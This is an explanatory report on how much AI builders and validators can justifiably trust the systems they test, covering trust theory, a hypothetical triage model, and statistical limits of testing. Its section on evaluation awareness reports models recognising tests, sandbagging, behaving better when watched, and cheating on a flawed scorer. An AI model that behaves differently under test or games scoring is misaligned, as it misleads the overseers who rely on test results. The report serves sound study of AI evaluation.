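# How far developers and engineers trust the AI systems they build and validate

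## What it means for a builder to trust a system

Trust in an AI system is a willingness to depend on it when its failure would have bad consequences. Researchers have studied this willingness for decades, mostly in people who operate finished machines, such as pilots and plant operators. The people who build the machines also trust them, and act on that trust earlier. A data scientist who believes that a model works stops testing it, and a manager who agrees approves its release. The people who later depend on the system usually don't know about either decision, though both affect them.

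In this report, a *builder* is anyone who designs, trains, codes or integrates an AI system, whatever their job title. A *validator* tests or approves the system before or during its use, from inside or outside the organisation that built it. An *end user* works with the finished system and had no part in building or testing it.

In a hypothetical hospital, a software team builds a model that sorts patients arriving at the emergency department into five levels of urgency, using their age, vital signs and the first notes a nurse types. The engineers are builders, the clinical safety officer who signs off the model is a validator, and the triage nurse is an end user. The patient has none of these roles but has the most to lose.

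### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on managers and employees. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to that person, whether or not the person can monitor or control the party. Trust therefore arises only where someone has something to lose.

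Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust, which is a willingness to take a risk, from the act of taking it. A supervisor who is willing to hand an important account to an employee trusts the employee, but she takes a risk only when she hands it over. In their model, she does so if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives in the situation. They also separated trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict his reaction, but they don't trust him enough to bring him any. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a triage model always underrates elderly patients can plan around the error, but has no reason to trust the model with those patients.

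Scholars disagree about whether people can trust machines at all. Mayer and colleagues wrote about trust in parties that the truster sees as having a will of their own. They pointed out that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) extended the idea to machines by defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) recounts some philosophers' objection that current AI is not conscious and so cannot betray anyone. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, considered the term "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense. If he is right, engineers strictly speaking rely on models and trust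 only people, though their confidence in a model shapes the test plan in the same way whether it is called trust or reliance. The objection is still a useful reminder that some apparent trust in a model is trust in the colleague who labelled the data or the vendor who supplied a component.

Lee and See placed trust in a chain that leads from beliefs to attitudes, intentions and then behaviour. Trust is an attitude, while *reliance*, actually depending on the system, is a behaviour that other factors also affect. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. Conversely, Baltes and colleagues note that many developers distrust the accuracy of AI coding assistants and use them anyway.

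*Trustworthiness* is a property of the system, the degree to which it does what people depend on it to do. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) points out that people trust systems that do not merit it and withhold trust from opaque systems that do. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the system's trustworthiness. *Overtrust* exceeds what the system can do, and *undertrust*, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it.

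A single level of trust is rarely right for a whole system, however well someone sets it. Lee and See therefore added two further measures. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability; when it is poor, a large drop in capability barely changes trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An engineer might depend on the triage model for adults with chest pain, doubt it for infants, and doubt it for all patients in the week after the hospital changes its record software. Mayer and colleagues made much the same point about people, arguing that "trust them to do what?" is the proper reply when someone asks whether you trust them.

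Trust can be well calibrated without resting on good evidence. Baltes and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy between *well-grounded* trust, which matches how trustworthy the system actually is, and *justified* trust, which rests on good evidence. An engineer who trusts a bad model after reading a careful-looking report with inflated test results has justified trust that is not well-grounded. Another who guesses correctly that a model is good has well-grounded trust with no justification. Over a career, the engineer who guesses is the greater worry, because the next guess may be wrong and guessing gives no warning of that.

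Temperament is also a poor guide to how well someone monitors a system. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people monitored automation of constant reliability. Those who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%, the opposite of what you would expect from the scale's name. One experiment on operators is weak evidence, but it gives laboratories and hospitals a reason not to rely on hiring suspicious people to stay safe.

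### What a builder's trust rests on

According to Lee and See, people base trust on three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the system does, including its record of reliability. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers made it and whether they intended the present use. These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that Mayer and colleagues thought people look for in each other.

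Lee and See had operators in mind. Builders have less of an advantage over operators than they seem to in judging a system's purpose, process and performance. A builder already knows the system's intended purpose, which an operator has to learn, but that knowledge is no evidence that the model does what was intended. The engineers on the triage team can describe the training process step by step and read every line of code around the model without knowing which patterns it learned. It may have learned that patients who come by ambulance are urgent, which holds until the ambulance service changes its rules about whom it carries. The team can judge performance on thousands of test cases, while the nurse has only last week's shifts, but the team's cases are old and the team selected them itself.

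People also infer one kind of information from another. Someone who understands how a system works will use that to estimate how well it performs, even without watching it run. This inference is tempting for builders, who remember how carefully they worked. Lee and See report that trust with several bases tends to be sturdier than trust with one. If that holds for builders, this sturdiness could also be a drawback. A builder whose sense of purpose, process and performance all comes from the same months of work may feel three kinds of support where there is only one, and may hold on to that feeling despite a bad test result.

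### Misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) sorts people's dealings with automation into four categories, including use, misuse and disuse. *Use* is when the operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting it, commonly because of false alarms. Designers often set the alarm without considering how rare the danger is, so most warnings are false and operators start ignoring them.

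*Abuse* differs from misuse and disuse because designers and managers commit it, not operators. Parasuraman and Riley used the term for designers automating functions, and managers deploying the automation, without due regard for the consequences for human performance. Neglect counts as abuse even without malice. The operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation, made up of whatever tasks are left over, which makes misuse and disuse more likely.

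Suppose the triage team automates the ranking of patients because that is the part it knows how to automate, and leaves the nurse to watch for mistakes without asking whether she can do that with twenty people waiting. She may accept the rankings without checking them, or start ignoring them after a run of false alerts. A reviewer who looks only at that shift will find the nurse's error but miss the team's earlier one. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, argue more generally that people's role becomes more important as automation grows more powerful, so designers who ignore the operator produce new and more catastrophic failures.

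A builder can abuse automation even with a modest opinion of the model. For example, a builder might accept that the model is wrong one time in ten but rashly assume that a nurse will catch the errors. That builder places too much trust in the combination of machine and person, which few teams test as a unit.

### Builder, validator and end user

People in the three positions differ in what they can know, what they can do about it and what they stand to gain or lose. The differences for the triage model are shown below.

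| | Evidence they see | What they can change | What they gain from release | What they bear if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Builder** | Training data, code, test scores, known defects; seldom the department on a busy night | The model, the test plan, the interface and, with managers, the release date | A finished project, credit, perhaps revenue | Rework, embarrassment, possibly a job; almost never an injury |
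| **Validator** | What the builders hand over, and the results of any tests of their own | Little in the system itself; they can demand evidence, set conditions or refuse approval | Inside the organisation, much what the builder gains; outside it, perhaps a fee | Professional or legal blame for a wrong approval |
| **End user** | The model's outputs on real patients, one at a time | Their own reliance: follow, check or override | Less work or better decisions, if the model is good | Blame at the bedside, and the distress of having followed a wrong ranking |

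The people who first see a system's faults cannot fix them. The nurse will be the first to notice that the model underrates quiet patients, but the engineer who can retrain it may not hear of the problem for months. The validator depends on the builder for much of the evidence, and the case for independent assessment starts from that dependence.

The last column matters because, in Mayer and colleagues' model, a person acts when trust exceeds perceived risk, so a person who perceives little risk needs little trust. An engineer who would lose a few weeks to rework if the model failed can reasonably, from her position, release it with a level of confidence that no patient would accept. Mayer and colleagues did not draw this conclusion; they studied relationships in which the person who trusts is also the one who gets hurt. In the hospital, the engineer is willing to take a risk to which the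 patient is vulnerable. An observer may therefore learn more from a release about who would be harmed by a failure than about how strongly anyone believed in the model.

Research on trust in AI has mostly studied the trust of people other than builders. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, analysed 78 texts collected by a working group of academics and industry professionals at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. The group chose the texts by suggestion and discussion, so they are not a random sample. Knowles and colleagues identified whose trust each text was about, and most often it was that of users. The two other types were "subjects", people such as patients whom an AI system affects without their using it, and "controllers", a mixed group of those who develop, purchase, monitor or regulate AI. They also examined 57 papers from a leading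 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, covering 2018 to 2021, and found a strong focus on subjects and a growing interest in controllers.

Even when controllers appear in this research, they are mostly the people who apply formal criteria to assure trustworthiness for others. Knowles and colleagues warn that these criteria may not match what users and subjects care about. For example, a system that a controller would call unbiased on a statistical measure may still seem unfair to the people it is used to judge. Much less of this research examines whether the controllers' own confidence is sound. Researchers have since studied developers' own trust far more, but in the studies of AI coding assistants that Baltes and colleagues review, developers are again users of a product somebody else built.

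### The system and the tools that go into it

A developer who writes the triage software with a coding assistant is both a builder of the triage system and an end user of the assistant. She can accept, check or reject each of the assistant's suggestions, but she cannot change how it works. A study that finds developers distrust their assistants has therefore not measured their trust in what they are building. A developer who distrusts the assistant might check its code so thoroughly that she ends up trusting her own product more.

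Both kinds of trust apply to code. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist, observed in 1984 that anyone who runs a program also relies on the compilers and tools that produced it, most of which that person cannot inspect. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends this observation to AI agents, systems that take a series of actions with tools, such as editing files and running tests. The paper distinguishes a developer's trust in an agent from one agent's reliance on another and from an organisation's reliance on the result. Its framework is conceptual and is offered as a basis for later experiments, but one of its examples is persuasive. If a developer reads a patch that makes a failing test pass before accepting it, the main question is whether the patch is correct and fits the surrounding code. If an agent commits the same patch without review,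 someone also has to ask how bad an undetected mistake would be, because nobody will see it until the software fails in use.

In the hospital, an agent might write a short function that fills in a normal value whenever a patient's temperature is missing. An engineer who reads the function may object to that assumption, but if nobody reads it, the assumption stays in the software, and the engineer who later says she trusts "the model" is relying on it too.

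### Five decisions between trust and harm

A builder's trust in a system affects patients only through decisions about how much to test, which hazards to disregard, which safeguards to drop, how much autonomy to grant and when to release. If the triage team's lead engineer trusts the model too much, for example, the team may test it too little or release it too early. Deadlines, contracts and the law also influence these decisions, so a builder may release a system she distrusts or keep testing one she trusts.

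She begins with *testing*. The model does well on 3,000 past records that the team kept out of its training. The plan also calls for an eight-week silent run, in which the model would rank real arrivals without showing anyone the result. She cancels it because she thinks the old records have already shown that the model works. Engineers distinguish *verification*, which Aleti and colleagues describe as checking that a team built the system correctly, from *validation*, checking that it built the right system. Testing on the held-out records does some of both, but only the silent run would have shown how well the model works in the department as it is now. The records also contain few examples of rare cases. If one visit in 500 is a child with sepsis, 3,000 records contain about six such children. Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as the opposite of taking a risk on someone, and testing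 is a builder's form of monitoring. By cancelling the run, she takes a risk on the model, though she may think of it as saving eight weeks.

Next the team lists the *hazards*, the things that could go wrong and hurt someone. Somebody suggests that the feed carrying temperatures from the bedside monitors could fail. That has not happened in four years of data, and the model has handled everything else, so the team leaves it off the list. The omission is easy to miss later, because an unlisted hazard gets no test or safeguard, and a reviewer who works through the list will find every item closed.

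The original design included a *safeguard* in which a second nurse would look at every patient the model placed in the two least urgent levels. The engineer drops this check because it takes staff time and would rarely have changed anything on the test records. With the same confidence, she gives the model more *autonomy*. Instead of suggesting a level for the nurse to confirm, it now reorders the queue by itself, and the nurse steps in if she notices something wrong. The team could delay the *release* until spring, but the model seems ready, so they launch it in December, just as winter infections change the mix of patients.

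One night in January, the temperature feed fails and the software fills in normal values. It therefore places a feverish child with early sepsis in the fourth of five triage levels. Because no second nurse checks the placement and the queue advances automatically, the child waits three hours.

Each decision had some justification. Several layers of checks would normally reassure a safety engineer, because a fault that gets past one can be caught by the next. But this depends on the layers failing independently, and here they did not, because one engineer's trust in the AI model had weakened them all. Her overtrust also removed the evidence that might have corrected it. In Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, people revise their trust based on outcomes. The silent run and the second nurse would have been her main ways of learning about outcomes, and without them the weeks before the accident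 looked like success.

The lead engineer could also make the opposite error and distrust a model that works well for adults and would make the department safer. She then extends the testing for a year, and the release is delayed twice. Much of the testing repeats common complaints that the team has already covered, because those records are easy to get. Her hazard list grows to two hundred entries in no particular order. It now includes the temperature feed, but at number 140, and nobody reads that far. She adds a warning whenever the model and the nurse disagree by even one level. Most of these warnings are trivial, so the nurses learn to click them away, which is the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley traced to false alarms. The model is only allowed to display a number beside a disclaimer, so busy staff have little reason to look at it.

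Undertrust also harms patients, but the harm is hard to see. When a released model fails, the failure can be traced to a particular patient. When a useful model is withheld, the patients it would have moved up the queue never find out. Builders are therefore more likely to be blamed for releasing a bad model than for withholding a good one, which encourages caution. The gains from release push the other way, and the balance varies between organisations. How much harm a delay does depends on how the hospital manages in the meantime. A year's delay may do little harm where experienced nurses triage well by hand, but it may lead to deaths in an understaffed department where patients deteriorate unnoticed in the waiting room.

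## How much confidence testing can justify

The lead engineer on the triage team cancelled the eight-week silent run because the model had already done well on 3,000 old records. Arithmetic can partly settle whether 3,000 records justify that much confidence. When a system passes every test, a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often it can plausibly fail. That limit is usually higher than people expect. It also holds only if the tests resemble the system's real use, and showing that they do is much harder than the calculation.

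### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and a tester draws n cases at random from those uses. The system handles each case correctly with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, meaning that knowing one result doesn't help predict another, the chance that the system handles all n correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they keep is the one at which

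(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%.

The bound's "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of 1% would get through 300 tests without a failure only about one time in twenty. The probability that this particular system fails less than 1% of the time also depends on how likely it was to be unreliable before anyone tested it, so it can be higher or lower than 95%.

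A failure rate of 1% may be tolerable in a spelling checker that a few hundred people use. Over a million uses, that rate means 10,000 failures, and 300 clean tests cannot rule it out. To lower the bound to one failure per million uses, the tester needs 3 million clean tests. A system at that bound has only a 37% chance of getting through a million uses without failing. A bound low enough to make that chance 95% requires about 58 million clean tests.

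One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so one failure in 300 tests gives a bound of roughly 1.6%. Teams often fix the fault, rerun the failed case and report 300 out of 300. The rule of three doesn't apply to that score, because the other 299 results come from an earlier version of the system and the team already knew the failed case when it made the fix. The team has to start the count again with fresh cases.

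The rule also applies separately to each kind of case that matters. The triage team's 3,000 records contain about six children with sepsis. Even if the model ranked all six correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for septic children would be 39%. This figure comes from the full equation because the shortcut 3/n is too crude for so few cases. A model could therefore score well on the whole set and still get a third of septic children wrong.

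### Driving to a fatality rate

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied the same calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

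By 2015, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a fatality. By the rule of three, that record was still consistent with a fatality rate more than 200 times that of human drivers. Showing a rate no higher than the human one would take about 275 million miles without a fatality. Fleets are larger now, but a company that collects those miles by carrying passengers gets most of the evidence after it has decided to release the system, too late to inform that decision.

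The figure of 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it assumes that no one dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate the death rate itself to within 20%. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of deaths, and 20% precision requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, reaching 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer, because deaths would be rarer.

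Injuries and crashes are common enough that test driving can show whether self-driving cars match human rates. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop estimated from the RAND graph that a hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough for crashes. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. A million miles on dry suburban roads in Arizona would provide little evidence of how safely the cars would drive in a Boston winter.

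### When 300 tests are fewer than 300

Multiplying the chances together assumes that the test results are independent. Test sets for language models often break this assumption, because writing ten variants each of 30 situations is quicker than writing 300 separate situations. If the variants of a situation succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the bound is nearly 10%.

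A tester can also count the wrong unit. Many safety tests consist of one prompt and one reply, but people use chatbots in whole conversations. In a November 2026 paper reported by Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, the AI company Anthropic criticised these single-prompt tests. In one of its examples, a user builds up a romance scam through questions that each look harmless. Anthropic therefore simulates whole conversations and fails the model if any reply is inappropriate. This stricter standard makes sense because if each reply had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a conversation of twenty replies would have an 18% chance of containing a harmful one.

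A test can also appear clean because nobody noticed the failure. Developers increasingly use one AI model to judge another's answers, and Anthropic warned that such judges can overlook harmful information, for instance when a warning accompanies it. If a judge misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so 300 apparently clean tests support a bound of 2% instead of 1%.

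### What the tester believed beforehand

The rule of three leaves out everything a builder knew before testing. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, includes that knowledge. Suppose a system is either safe and never fails, or unsafe and fails 1% of the time, and it passes 300 independent, representative tests. Before the tests, a builder was 90% sure the system was safe, and a sceptic was 50% sure.

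Of 1,000 such systems, the builder expects 900 to be safe and 100 to be unsafe. All 900 safe systems pass. Each unsafe one passes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so about 5 of the 100 also pass. Since 900 of the 905 passing systems are safe, the builder's confidence that a passing system is safe rises to 99.5%. The sceptic expects 500 safe systems and 500 unsafe ones. All the safe systems pass, along with 24.5 of the unsafe ones on average, so the sceptic's confidence rises to 500 out of 524.5, or 95.3%.

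So far the tests have brought two people who disagreed sharply fairly close together. But the calculation assumes that the tests include whatever conditions make an unsafe system fail. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they don't, as when no record in a triage test set comes from a day when the temperature feed was down. For the builder, 20 of the 100 unsafe systems now pass however long the testing goes on, and about 4 of the other 80 pass by luck. Of the 924 systems that pass, 24 are therefore unsafe, and the builder's confidence falls to 97.4%. For the sceptic, 100 unsafe systems pass because the tests miss those conditions and 19.6 pass by luck, so her confidence falls to 500 out of 619.6, or 80.7%.

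More tests can remove only the ones that passed by luck. If the sceptic kept testing forever and never saw a failure, the 19.6 would shrink towards zero but the 100 would remain, so her confidence would approach 500 out of 600, or about 83%.

| | Before testing | 300 clean tests, full coverage | 300 clean tests, 20% chance of a gap | Unlimited clean tests, same gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Builder** | 90% | 99.5% | 97.4% | 97.8% |
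| **Sceptic** | 50% | 95.3% | 80.7% | 83.3% |

The sceptic reaches 83% confidence after about 510 tests, and another million would add only a third of a percentage point. Better coverage would help her much more. If the team cut the chance of a coverage gap from 20% to 5%, perhaps by deliberately unplugging the temperature feed, she would reach 91% with the original number of tests. The triage team's silent run would have been worth the eight weeks for the same reason.

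The builder's figures look better throughout only because she started at 90%, since she saw the same tests. That starting figure is justified if it rests on sound design work, but if it rests on her having spent a year on the project, her results will still reflect her overtrust even though the calculation is correct.

### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

Aircraft controls and similar systems have to meet far stricter targets than 1%. Regulators and engineers have traditionally asked for a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out what testing to that standard would involve. They treated the software as a black box, feeding it inputs and checking outputs. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour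 mission, one copy of the system would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours, which is more than a million years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

A *reliability growth model* is a curve fitted to a program's failure rate as developers fix its bugs. Developers use it to predict the failure rate of the corrected program without testing it from scratch. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to under 0.001 over the first six bugs. Extending that curve, they calculated that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The late bugs almost never cause failures, so finding them takes as long as testing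 the finished program.

Redundancy does not solve this problem either. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 missions, and fail independently, both fail on the same mission once in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli objected that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates, because testers would have to wait for the joint failures. They also found the theoretical arguments for independence too weak to replace experimental evidence.

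Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently in service but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes 1.3 years. At one input a minute, it takes 1,900 years. The exception is harder to apply to a triage model, even though the model ranks a patient only every few minutes and can run on thousands of records in parallel. Someone also has to check each ranking by finding out how sick the patient really was, and Butler and Finelli noted that checking answers often takes much longer than running the program.

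Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate and then watches the system run for some time without failing. For this observer, the chance that the system survives a further period is the time already observed divided by the total of the two periods. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and about one chance in a thousand of surviving the next million. Anyone who is confident about a million hours after watching a thousand must have had nearly all of that confidence before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that formal proofs, experience with similar products and records of the development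 process could not support the most extreme claims, alone or in combination. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

### What design evidence can add

Engineers reply that a company already has evidence about a driverless car's safety before putting it on the road. The company has simulated the car, analysed its hazards and installed backup brakes, and it would be odd to ignore this work. Engineers usually set out such evidence in a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

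Some design evidence is better than any number of tests. Suppose the triage software contains a fixed rule that no child with a fever goes below the third level of urgency, whatever the model recommends. An engineer can check the rule, which covers cases that no test set contains, by reading ten lines of code. But the rule still depends on assumptions. It would not have helped the child in January, because it would have used the same invented normal temperature as the model.

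*Conservative Bayesian* methods use design evidence without overstating it. A full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which no assessor can honestly supply. In the conservative version, she commits to one statement she can defend, and the rest is filled in with the assumptions least favourable to the system. For example, an assessor might be 90% sure, from the design evidence, that a driverless car is at least ten times safer than a human driver. The least favourable assumption about the 90% is that the car is exactly ten times safer. For the other 10%, it is that the car is only just worse than a human driver, because such a car takes the most driving to expose. Under these assumptions, about 76 million miles without a death, a little over a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, would make her 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human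 driver.

An assessor who began at 50% confidence would need 300 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock's figure, while one who began at 95% would need none. The method is therefore only as good as the evidence for the starting confidence, and a company in a hurry has a reason to start high. One of the researchers who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way discussed its limits in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to the safety engineers' mailing list in December 2025. He thought the approach was more realistic than considering only mileage, but said that strong claims remained hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving still depended heavily on confidence before it.

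Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, was less pessimistic, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practically in every case. Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, worried that teams who only follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk where they could have quantified reliability. This conflicts less with Butler and Finelli than the two titles suggest, because their calculation concerns failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and many useful systems don't need to be that reliable.

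The harder problem for AI is that there is little design evidence. Engineers can compare a flight-control program's code with its specification, but no such document describes what the triage model learned. The builder of a learned system therefore has less reason for high confidence before testing than an aircraft engineer has, and must rely more on tests.

### When the model recognises the test

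Unlike a brake controller, a large language model can sometimes tell a test from real use, which developers call *evaluation awareness*. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien writes that a model might exploit this by underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, known as sandbagging, or by appearing safer and more cooperative than it is.

Either would undermine the rule of three, which bounds the failure rate under test conditions. The bound applies to real use only if the system behaves the same way there. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 300 tests without a failure, only the 60 it did not recognise are informative, so the bound rises from 1% to 5%. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no bound on its failure rate in use. Recognition has the same effect in the sceptic's calculation as the gap in coverage, and more tests of the same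 kind cannot remove it.

Anthropic's own measurements suggest that the problem is growing. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, which describes the model's testing, the company used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine transcripts of automated behavioural audits. A judge model then scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong forum post by cheema (2026), this awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

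A validator can't tell from these percentages how far to discount the test results. A model that notices a test might behave better, behave worse or choose a different but equally safe course, and cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The percentages may also be too low. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company acknowledged in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

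In OpenAI's study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six of the company's models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it encounters during a long task, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Surprisingly, all six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their written reasoning, the models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

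The models' success seems to depend more on what they think a test is for than on whether they know it is a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of those where they guessed it was about resisting prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions planted in material an agent reads. A model that mistakes a warning for a planted attack has a reason to ignore it. When Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment to check the cause, telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the right purpose raised its success substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, and six models from one company are a small sample.

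*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested. Given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, the model did so in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. The result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because "agent behaviour" is a fair hint at what the test was for. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an exploitable flaw. A clean record on obvious traps would lead a developer to rule out this kind of failure.

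Evaluation awareness can make misbehaviour look either rarer or more common than it is, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges, so a validator cannot correct for it by adding a safety margin. OpenAI also acknowledges that tests must become more realistic as models improve. One way it tries to achieve this is deployment simulation, in which its researchers rerun recent real conversations with a new model before release. This brings the tests closer to the random draw from real use that the rule of three requires, but a simulated tool that returns inconsistent results can still reveal to the model that it is being tested.

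Outside validators also have less evidence than the company that built the model. Real conversations are private, so laboratories usually cannot share them, and OpenAI concedes that the most informative evidence about a model's behaviour is often available only to its developer.

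## Experiments on builders' judgement

In the Bayesian example, the builder ended up more confident than the sceptic only because she started at 90%. Whether that was sensible depends on how well builders judge the systems they work on. Researchers can test this by giving people a system whose quality the researchers already know and checking whether their confidence matches its quality. Most participants in these experiments have been students, or professionals judging a model that somebody else built, so the results may not fully apply to working builders.

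### Does studying AI protect against overtrust?

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how easily AI impresses people who have studied it and people who haven't. XAI, or explainable AI, is the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people. The study recruited 96 undergraduates from an AI course at a large American public university and 83 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A screening test confirmed that the students knew some AI and that the online workers knew no AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education.

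All participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots succeeding and failing at this task. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained themselves. The first gave reasons in conversational English, the second announced each move ("I will move right") without a reason, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers.

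The numbers were the robot's *Q-values*. A robot trained by reinforcement learning learns through trial and error to estimate how much reward will follow each action in each situation. These estimates are its Q-values, and it takes the action with the highest one. An observer who knew which number belonged to which move could predict the robot's next step, but couldn't tell whether it was avoiding a boulder or heading for the food. Ehsan and colleagues didn't explain any of this to participants.

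The robots behaved identically, so their performance gave participants no reason to have more confidence in one than in another. Participants still had favourites when they ranked the robots on five qualities, and both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons first overall. The table shows which of the other two robots each group preferred.

| Quality | Students of AI | People with no AI background |
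|---|---|---|
| **Understandable** | Announcing robot | Announcing robot |
| **Friendly** | Announcing robot | Announcing robot |
| **Intelligent** | Numbers robot | No clear difference |
| **Inspires confidence** | No clear difference | Announcing robot |
| **Deserves a second chance** | No clear difference | Announcing robot |

The students found the numbers robot harder to understand than the announcing robot but thought it was more intelligent. Across all five qualities, the students' odds of giving the numbers robot a higher rank were 2.15 times those of the online workers.

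Participants also explained their rankings in writing. Many students took the numbers as a sign that the robot had a method and believed they could use them to find faults, though they admitted that they didn't know what the numbers meant. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," one wrote. A few worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number, and even fewer guessed that the numbers measured expected reward. Some of the online workers, by contrast, were impressed because they couldn't understand the numbers, and concluded that only an intelligent machine would produce them.

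Ehsan and colleagues concluded that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers and that the students were more prone to it. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. The students ranked the numbers robot significantly higher than the online workers did for confidence, understandability and a second chance, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked its intelligence. Participants also had to rank the robots without ties, so anyone who thought all three equally capable could not say so.

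The students' preference was also more reasonable than it looks, because the numbers determined the robot's moves. The chatty robot's reasons came from a separate translation model, which produced plausible remarks that a person might make while doing the same thing, not a record of how the robot chose. People liked this explanation best, although it had the loosest connection to the robot's decisions.

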